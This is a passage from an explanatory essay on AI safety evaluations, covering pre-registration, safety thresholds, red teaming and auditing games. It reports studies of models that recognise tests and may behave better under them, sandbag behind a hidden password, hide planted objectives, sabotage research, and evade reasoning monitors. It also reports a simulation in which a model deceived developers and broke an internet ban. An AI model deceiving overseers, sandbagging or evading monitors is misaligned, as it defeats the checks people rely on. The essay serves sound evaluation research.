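| Scorer | An automatic check that counts only complete solutions | Metrics in phase 1, scoring rubrics in phase 4 |
| Sample size | Ten attempts at each exercise | Phase 1, as a target for the uncertainty of the result |
| Threshold | The top of the 95 percent confidence interval lies below the apprentice's score | Phase 1 |
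| Action | Release if below, add safeguards if above, test further if unclear | Phase 6 |

Registration comes at the end of phase 3, so a team could follow the protocol and still choose its exclusions, its scoring rubric and its response to the result afterwards. Carro and colleagues say they do not cover in detail how to use results to decide on deployment, because that depends on the setting. They also wrote mainly for small and medium-sized teams, which seldom have to argue that a model won't help attackers. For a safety case, the evaluator should make all three decisions before registration.

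The most serious omission from pre-registered evaluation plans is how hard testers will try to elicit dangerous abilities. Developers usually hope to find none, and careless testing makes that result more likely, whereas in a drug trial it tends to hide the effect the company usually hopes to find. Unless the plan specifies the level of effort, testers can get a reassuring score by stopping early.

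A plan for a language model also has to cover details that don't arise in a drug trial, such as the exact prompts and what happens to answers the scorer cannot read. For tests on human volunteers, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) advises choosing a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase in what people can do with the model's help. Rare harms need far larger samples. If evaluators find no effect, they should have to show that any remaining effect is within a limit they set beforehand.

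Two cases from April 2026 show why an evaluation plan should state both the threshold and the action it triggers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the company's published definition of "High" cyber capability, and OpenAI responded with extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. On a long simulated network attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. Yet Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic held the model back anyway, but outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the policy.

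Readers seldom have a second result to compare with the developer's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent margin about half the time. The paper's reporting framework asks evaluators to register hypotheses, methods, thresholds and decision rules before running an evaluation.

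### Evidence from heart trials and psychology

Medicine and psychology adopted pre-registration earlier, and in both fields far fewer registered studies have found what their authors were looking for.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. The American trial registry opened in 2000, and researchers in the later trials had to declare their main outcome in advance. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had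 not made the declaration.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before the researchers collect any data. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

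These are large differences, but neither study proves that registration caused them. The heart trials all switched to registration at about the same time, so there was no unregistered group to compare with. Standard care for heart patients had also improved, so a new drug had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments that were easiest to find. In psychology, researchers chose whether to write a registered report, and many chose it in order to repeat a study they doubted. Replications can't explain the whole gap, because only half of the registered reports that were not replications had a positive result. But a registered report also guarantees publication, so the gap partly reflects failed studies that would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

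Randomly assigning research teams to register their studies or not would settle the question. Until someone does that, the strongest evidence is the twelve heart trials, because they show the alternative results that registration stopped the researchers from promoting.

### One registered study of AI safety tests

Pre-registration is still rare in AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it pre-registers evaluations, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in the field. Gringras's own study is among the largest exceptions. It is also unusually informative about what registration can and cannot do, because he published a list of every departure from his plan.

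Gringras, a researcher at Harvard, tested whether a model's safety scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that manages how it works through a task. He ran six leading models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, on four benchmarks that measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. He pre-registered that he would treat differences within two percentage points as negligible.

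Two of the scaffolds each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, within the margin. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, which almost never received the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options on a subset of questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss. At least part of the drop therefore came from how the scaffold presented the test.

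The averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, while the average across models barely changed. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is not reliable enough to use in deciding whether to release a model.

The map-reduce result led him to run a smaller experiment on question format, with 220 questions, five models and 4,400 answers. Each question appeared once with multiple-choice options and once without.

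| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share resisting) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias (share unbiased) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

If a developer had promised a score of at least 95 percent on the bias benchmark, these models would on average have failed with multiple-choice questions and passed with open-ended ones. Registering only the name of a benchmark therefore isn't enough. Gringras froze the design of this experiment before collecting data but still labels it exploratory. He also warns that he scored the two formats differently, matching multiple-choice answers to a key and using another AI model to judge open-ended ones. The differences of about 5 to 20 points therefore come from the whole procedure and are weak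 evidence of how safe the models are.

How unreadable answers are scored could matter as much as the format. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.6 points less safe with one scaffold when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 0.6 points safer when he left them out.

#### The scorer that was not in the plan

Gringras had registered an AI judge as the scorer for the refusal benchmark, but an earlier version of his paper used a cruder method that searched each answer for phrases typical of a refusal. When he went back to the registered judge, the two methods agreed poorly, and four of his five exploratory findings changed. A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared. DeepSeek's model had seemed to get 14.2 points worse on borderline requests, but under the judge it improved by 3.6 points. The measured rate of information leakage inside the scaffolds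 fell from 39.3 to 4.4 percent.

Registration did not stop him from using the wrong scorer, but it gave him and his readers a record to check the paper against. The main map-reduce result was less vulnerable to the mistake because a fixed answer key determined about four-fifths of the scores.

#### Questions that measured something else

Gringras also found that the 500 questions he had registered as a sycophancy test did not test sycophancy. They asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models). He registered a new set of 500 questions in an addendum and kept the old set as a control.

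If he had stuck to his plan, he would have reported that scaffolds do not significantly worsen sycophancy, because none of them significantly lowered scores on the factual questions. That null result would have been worthless even though the plan would have been public and time-stamped. Someone who read ten of the questions beforehand could have prevented this, which is a good reason to have an outsider review a plan before the evaluators collect data.

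He also lists smaller departures. A configuration error halved the permitted length of the scaffolded answers, he replaced his main statistical model, and a follow-up study that was supposed to use fresh questions reused old ones. One of his four specific predictions about how scaffolds would affect particular benchmarks came true. He also built much of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The map-reduce effect remains, at 5.6 points, when that model is excluded, but he asks for an independent team to repeat the study.

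### Tests run quietly before registration

When a doctor registers a drug trial, the patients have not yet taken the drug, so the result is unknown. An AI evaluator, however, can run the whole test in an afternoon, adjust it until the model passes, and register the final version the next morning. The time stamp would be genuine and the paper would match the registered plan, so neither would reveal the earlier runs.

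Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering an experiment for an unreleased model. The researcher develops the method on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. The rule must be precise enough that a stranger could apply it to any new release. The plan also sets a limit on unreadable answers, above which the researcher moves to the next eligible model.

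To test the idea, they chose two questions with known answers. One was what share of some peer reviews written in 2020 were the work of AI, presumably none. The other was how often people ate less on the second of two days, which is half the time. They then applied 11 configurations of prompts and settings to 20 models, and counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if it pushed the answer at least three points in the wrong direction. When a configuration succeeded on one model, it failed on the next 73.9 percent of the time for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diets.

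They also followed their own advice and, on 25 March 2026, pre-registered the experiment for future models. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify. Six of the seven configurations that had manipulated the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Registering for the next model would block most such manipulation, but far from all. When the eligible models all came from one provider, the protection was weaker but still blocked at least half. This case matters most for a developer testing its own successive models. The experiments also concern researchers who use language models as measuring instruments, and nobody has yet tried the method on a test of dangerous abilities.

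Pre-registration needs one change when applied to safety tests. An academic can't access an unreleased model, but its developer can run tests on it for months before release. The developer would therefore have to register before training starts, or an outside evaluator would have to register before getting access. Making the plan public also creates a risk, since the developer could train the next model to do well on the planned tests.

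Another approach is to count every attempt, finished or not, against a fixed allowance for error, as *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) does in its protocol for auditing AI systems that do research. If the total allowance is a 5 percent chance of a false pass, for example, an evaluator who wants five attempts might get 1 percent for each, and so would need much stronger evidence each time. This would work for safety tests only if someone other than the evaluator counted the attempts, which a company could allow by sharing its logs.

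Pre-registration can also be weaker than the word suggests. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means that the researchers saved a file in their own project repository and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Both papers state that no third party held the record. The hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not when the researchers wrote the file or whether they had another version with a different prediction. This is no reason to suspect either paper, and *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* reports that no rule passed the strictest of its three preset standards. A developer with a product to release would have a stronger motive to cheat, so it should deposit its plan with a third party.

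### Confidential registration at government institutes

Some evaluation plans are too dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed protocol for testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would have to describe the hard steps. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that national AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, run a secure registry. Only approved auditors could read the plans, and independent experts would review the methods before data collection began.

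The review is the more valuable half of the proposal. A time-stamped archive needs little expertise to run, but it would have accepted Gringras's factual questions as a sycophancy test. Reviewers might have noticed the mismatch, and they could have asked how much elicitation the evaluators planned. An archive that developers could not read would also keep outside evaluators' test questions from leaking into training data.

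The proposal would require governments to hire experts and get companies to cooperate, which they already find difficult. The public would also have to trust that the confidential plan matched the published result, so the institute would need to announce at least when the developer filed the plan and whether the developer followed it.

### A fixed threshold on a poor proxy

An evaluator can follow a pre-registered plan exactly and still reach a useless verdict if the test does not predict the danger. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported this problem with its own tests in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025).

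In May 2024 Apollo built tests for abilities that a scheming model would need, such as reasoning about itself or keeping track of what other people know. In one test, the model must write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks, so it has to notice the filter and disable it. Tests like these are called precursors, because a rising score is supposed to give warning before the dangerous behaviour appears. That December Apollo published direct tests of whether a model deceives its developers when put in a situation where its goals conflict with theirs.

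Apollo later ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, and measured how well the precursors would have predicted the direct results. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each of three difficulty levels. Some pairs rarely missed a scheming model, but often only because they were trivially true. The easy precursors were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Many models scored zero on the hard ones because each depended on a single unlikely insight. In the filter task, the model had to guess, without any hint, that something was altering its output.

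Apollo calls the predictive power of the precursor tests clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions, although it had used them in its own assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The evidence is modest, as Apollo says, because it comes from one small set of tests in a research note less rigorous than a full paper. The direct tests also don't separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Even so, a developer that had pre-registered a rule in May 2024 that models with low precursor scores needed no further tests for scheming could have followed the rule exactly and cleared models that schemed in the direct tests. Apollo recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

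### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

Drug companies register trials under rules that someone else enforces, whereas an AI developer usually sets its thresholds in a policy that it wrote and can amend. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that commitment, the change Nathan Calvin objected to. It also separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the stricter measures into the industry recommendations.

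Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than it expected, because some models had clearly come close to one but tests could not show whether they had crossed it. On biological weapons, for instance, models did too well on quick tests for the company to argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards for the highest levels, that governments had been slow to act, and that the world might end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

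The point about ambiguity is serious and agrees with Apollo's experience. It is also a reason to set sharper thresholds and register a rule for unclear results. The other reasons have nothing to do with measurement. A company that gives them is saying that it would not have wanted to stop even if the tests had been clear, which is almost exactly what Greenblatt predicted.

Anthropic announced the change, keeps old versions of the policy available and explained its reasons at some length, as anyone who departs from a pre-registered plan should. The timing is harder to defend because its models were already close to the old thresholds. A company that changes a rule at that point is in the same position as the evaluator who looked for leaked exercises after seeing a score of 22 percent.

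OpenAI dealt with the same problem differently. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it said in advance that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This gives OpenAI considerable discretion, but outsiders can at least check whether the condition has been met.

A developer could also apply a revised threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun, and publish the current model's verdict under both the old threshold and the new one. If the two verdicts differed, readers would know that the model had passed because the threshold had changed.

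## Red teaming and the value of a failed search for faults

An evaluator who follows a registered plan can find only the failures that the plan provides for. Red teaming is a more open-ended attempt to make a system, or the argument for its safety, fail, and the attackers may change their approach whenever they learn something. They may try to bring out harmful behaviour in an AI model, or look for a way its safety case could be wrong even if every test result in it is accurate.

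When a red team finds no faults, developers often cite this in the safety case as evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the red team was to find a fault if there was one, and developers seldom report that likelihood.

### What a clean run of prompts proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a null result should change a reader's mind. If the model is unsafe, a single trial brings out harm with probability *q₁*. If it is acceptably safe, the probability is a smaller number, *q₀*, which may still be above zero because a safe model can slip now and then. When the trials are independent, the unsafe model gets through *n* of them cleanly with probability (1 − *q₁*)ⁿ, and the safe one with probability (1 − *q₀*)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the null result:

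Λ = [(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ

A reader multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. For one trial with *q₀* = 0, Λ is 1 − *q₁*, which is the factor 1 − *d* from the clean-check formula.

AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model would comply with 0.1 percent of such requests and a safe one with 0.05 percent. The unsafe model would get through all 520 prompts without complying 59 percent of the time, and the safe one 77 percent of the time. Because either model would probably pass, a clean run is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Someone who thought the model as likely to be unsafe as safe would lower the chance that it is unsafe only from 50 to 44 percent.

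The same benchmark gives good evidence about more common harms. If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a safe one on 0.5 percent, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and 520 cut them to about a fourteenth. Even a single failure in 520 prompts would lower those odds, because an unsafe model would fail about five times on average.

If the harm is ten times rarer, ten times as many clean prompts are needed. In the table, the safe model always fails half as often as the unsafe one, because 50 percent is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

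| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The choice of column depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one should ask for the last column. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. At that size, a clean run can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only if an unsafe model fails more often than about once in 70,000 prompts. Some kinds of catastrophic misuse may be rarer than that, though nobody has measured them well. If they are, enlarging the benchmark won't help, and the developer has to rely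 on other evidence.

Assuming that a safe model fails half as often makes null results look somewhat weaker than they might be. But even if the safe model never failed, 520 clean prompts at the 0.1 percent rate would give a ratio of only 0.59.

A developer whose tests find no failures can still report an upper limit on the failure rate. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts rules out a rate above 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. When Kaur compared two leading benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from chat users, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Real attackers may write prompts much closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle this. Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models, and only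 one gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for any harm rate.

### Skilled attackers and positive controls

Kaur's formula also covers red-teamers who adapt as they go, whether they are people or AI agents. The whole campaign then counts as one trial, because each attempt builds on the one before. An expert who sends a hundred probes in one sitting, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting the probes as a hundred trials would vastly exaggerate the evidence. To run a second trial, someone else has to start again without seeing the expert's notes.

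A good red-teaming campaign that finds no harm can provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of clean benchmark prompts. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failure to find harm cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds, so the failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence if unsafe models produce harm on 0.1 percent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 percent.

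If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of both unsafe and safe models, its failure gives no evidence about which kind of model the team faced. If the rates are 90 percent for unsafe models and 85 percent for safe ones, five independent campaigns that all fail provide only 2.92 bits of evidence that the model is safe. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a red team's high success rate is no guide to the value of its failures, which depends on the gap between the two rates.

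To estimate *q₁*, the red team needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### Models that recognise tests

The exponent *n* in the formula is correct only if the trials are independent. Prompts written from the same template break this assumption, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide roughly as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

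If a model can recognise tests, its trials are not independent, because a single judgment by the model can decide the outcome of all of them. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a safe model on 0.5 percent, so that 520 prompts without a failure would normally be good evidence of safety. If there is a 10 percent chance that the unsafe model recognises the benchmark and behaves perfectly throughout, its chance of a clean run rises from about 0.5 percent to about 10.5 percent. The safe model, which still fails at its usual rate, has a 7.4 percent chance. The clean run then slightly favours the unsafe hypothesis, by a ratio of 1.4. A recognition chance of about 7 percent is enough to cancel the evidence completely.

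More prompts make this worse. After 1,000 clean prompts, the ratio would be about 15, because a safe model that occasionally slips would almost certainly have done so by then. If the safe model never slips, a clean run remains evidence of safety, but the ratio cannot fall below 0.1 however long the test runs. Red-teamers who measure *q₁* on a control that doesn't recognise tests will also overestimate their chance of catching a model that does.

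Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model scored highest. These scores don't show that a model considers the question when nobody asks, or that it acts on the answer.

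Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that puts models in control of simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous situations may have looked most like tests. In one episode the model concluded that it was probably in a test and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier studies that altered models' awareness of tests and reports that the effects varied in size and direction. In one of these studies, adding or removing remarks expressing suspicion in the reasoning hardly changed the answers.

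Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test probably underestimates how many it could recognise. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, simulated work inside an AI company to see whether pre-release Claude models would sabotage safety research. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that every model, when asked afterwards, classified all the transcripts containing sabotage as tests. A preview of Opus 4.7 raised the subject unprompted more often than any other model, but in only 21.7 percent of runs. The question may have suggested the answer to the models, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

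OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, thought the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because it so often recognised tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the company's monitors did not catch it. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is especially dangerous for a safety case built on low capability scores, because it produces the scores the developer hopes for. Six days after publishing the card, when the model had already launched, OpenAI rightly added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

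Tests can also miss failures for simpler reasons. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations missed. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen. The old evaluations may have covered too little of what the model did over many hours.

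### Planting faults and counting who finds them

Researchers can measure a red team's detection probability by planting a fault without telling the searchers what it is, then counting how many teams find it. This is usually called an auditing game. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Four teams are too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true detection probability from about 19 to 99 percent.

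People who know the answer cannot play the game again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to success, and an outside evaluator with only a chat window would have neither. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read its transcripts to identify them.

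#### The sandbagging game

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI and its collaborators had a red team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained. The red team gave two of the three benign models harmless oddities, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to see whether the blue team would raise false alarms.

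In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. After 160 hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that the only model fit for release was one that was actually sandbagging on most of the tests.

In the second phase the team could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on the tests where one of them was underperforming. The training also raised some benign models' scores, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly to remove any sandbagging before measuring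 ability, even if nobody can tell whether there was any. This would help developers learn what their models can do, though a model that underperforms for reasons of its own may resist the training better than these artificial ones did.

#### Larger tests, and the problem of false alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which automatically generated varied text for the model to continue. Extra access sometimes lowered the rate. It fell to 22.3 percent with a technique that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, partly because the altered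 models confessed to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

Detection also depended heavily on the training method the researchers used to plant the fault, with average success across tools ranging from 22.2 to 51.3 percent. Nobody knows which method best resembles the way a fault would arise in a real frontier model, so a red team's score on one sort of planted fault is weak evidence of its chance of finding another sort.

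The investigator could make ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any of them was right, which measures *q₁* but not *q₀*. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor often raised false alarms when it examined answers from an ordinary model with no planted quirk. Depending on the prompt, it correctly concluded that there was nothing to find in 8 to 53 percent of cases. Its usual mistake was to report a vague, harmless-sounding goal, such as keeping users engaged, which a sensible reader could discount.

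An Anthropic study from January 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues), had better results. The team trained three versions of a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two benign ones for comparison. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who audits models before real releases then had two hours to review the results, and identified all five correctly. The agent's summary identified only one saboteur. Its averages hid clear evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

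The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the study shows that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that isn't trying to hide. This is probably close to a best case for the audit. A post on Redwood Research's blog expresses doubt that current methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now. Its author thinks this matters less today, because current models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, but expects developers to rely much more on these audits later.

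People do not do well at auditing AI safety research itself. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 human auditors flagged 51 percent of sabotaged projects and 31 percent of honest ones, and fully identified a given planted fault only 17 percent of the time. Their AUROC, here the chance that a random audit of a sabotaged project ended in more suspicion than one of an honest project, was 0.59, not significantly better than guessing.

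We can calculate Λ for a clean verdict from the studies that included honest work or benign models, treating each audit as one trial.

| What the auditors examined | Unsafe cases flagged (*q₁*) | Safe cases flagged (*q₀*) | Λ for a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models, without training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | No safe model got a clean verdict |
| Sandbagging models, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
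| Overt saboteurs, examined by a researcher and an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Sabotaged research, examined by human auditors | 51% | 31% | 0.71 |

The figures from the games with five models are very rough. Three catches out of three are compatible with a true detection probability as low as 37 percent, so the zero does not mean certainty. The last row rests on 104 audits, but one researcher carried out all the sabotage. That row implies that a clean verdict from one of these auditors should reduce the odds of sabotage by less than a third.

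Adding more human auditors helped less than it would have if their chances of finding each fault had been independent. Three to six of them had a chance to find each fault planted in the research projects. If every audit had had an independent 17 percent chance of fully identifying each fault, at least one auditor would have fully identified nearly 60 percent of the faults. The actual figure was 42 percent, because some faults were much harder to find than others and the auditors tended to miss the same ones. The strongest AI models probably identified more faults per audit than the people did, and some caught faults that every person had missed. People also fully identified one fault that no AI model noticed. A mixed team should therefore miss fewer faults than either group alone, though all the audits together still failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 faults.

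Tests with planted faults need the same safeguards against hindsight as other evaluations. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a study of medical software, the researchers time-stamped their plan and judging rules before training any of the models, and sealed the list of planted flaws before the audit. The AI auditor, which could only query the models, found most of the reversed effects in all three runs. It missed one in every run, though a simple script caught it.

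### Searching the argument for defeaters

Finding flaws in the reasoning of a safety case takes no access to the model, only the full text of the argument and people who want to break it. Barrett and colleagues call this a dialectical method, in which challengers have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. A systematic search goes through the following steps:

1. Write out every step of the argument, including the assumptions its author left unstated. In the cyber example, a reader can easily take for granted that failure on the proxy tasks means failure in real attacks.
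2. For each step, ask how all the supporting claims could be true and the conclusion still false. The model might score below the apprentice baseline in the tests and above it when an attacker gives it better tools.
3. State each doubt precisely enough for someone to check. "Elicitation may have been weak" invites a general reassurance, whereas "the testers never let the model use a debugger" is either true or false.
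4. Rank the defeaters so that the most important come first.
5. Ask the author to answer each one with evidence, a change to the system or a weaker claim. The challenger should judge whether the answer works, and any doubt that remains should stay visible in the safety case.

Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by how much each could lower confidence in the top-level claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. Their seven-part argument about detecting and stopping a new kind of attack within a week shows why the order matters. Multiplying the seven confidences gave 0.17. Settling doubts about a part to raise it from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the total to about 0.26. Raising a part from 0.9 to 0.99 would lift it only to about 0.19, and might well take more work. An author left to choose would probably still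 work on the stronger part, because there is already plenty of evidence for it.

The safety case's author should search for faults first, since people who write down reasons against their own answer tend to judge it more accurately. But authors will miss some faults however hard they look, so Barrett and colleagues want challengers from inside and outside the company. Insiders know which tests the team abandoned and which results surprised it. Outsiders don't share the team's assumptions or its stake in the release. Both groups need someone who knows how real attackers work, because a machine learning specialist may not notice that a list of attack scenarios is unrealistic.

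### Building a counter-case

Reviewers searching for defeaters examine one step at a time, so they may find ten small doubts without seeing that together they add up to a plausible disaster. A counter-case, a structured argument that the system is *not* safe, can bring these doubts together. To build one, a reviewer starts with the opposite of the safety case's top-level claim, describes the most plausible way it could be true, and breaks that account into sub-claims with evidence for each. The reviewer then compares the two cases to find where they disagree. Outside reviewers have already built counter-cases against an argument by Google DeepMind.

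GPT-6 Astra makes a good example. According to Transformer, OpenAI reported that Astra never cheated in a test that tempted it to do so on hard problems, much as its agents had in the Hugging Face incident. A safety case might use this score to argue that Astra stays within its instructions. A counter-case could run as follows:

- Astra recognises tests more often than earlier models did, so it may behave better in them than in real work.
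- It can control what it writes in its reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may miss misbehaviour.
- In a simulation by UK AISI based on the summer's incidents, it wrote malicious code and deceived developers to solve a task, in some runs despite an explicit ban on using the internet.

Supporters of the model can reply that Astra often considered that the environment in UK AISI's simulation might not be real, so it might have acted differently in a real one. They can also cite OpenAI's replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The dispute is then about whether Astra behaves the same way in real work as it does in tests. A perfect score on another test would not settle this, because we would expect one either way. Monitoring real use would be more informative, provided that the monitors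 do not rely only on reasoning that Astra can control.

An item of evidence supports a safety case only if it is more likely when the case is true than when the counter-case is true. If it is equally likely either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the author should not count it, however much effort the test took.

A counter-case does not have to be convincing to be useful. If a red team tries and fails to build a convincing one, that is another null result, and its value depends on how good the team is at finding faults. A developer could measure this by giving the team a copy of the safety case with planted errors, such as a missing assumption or a threshold that doesn't match the evidence.

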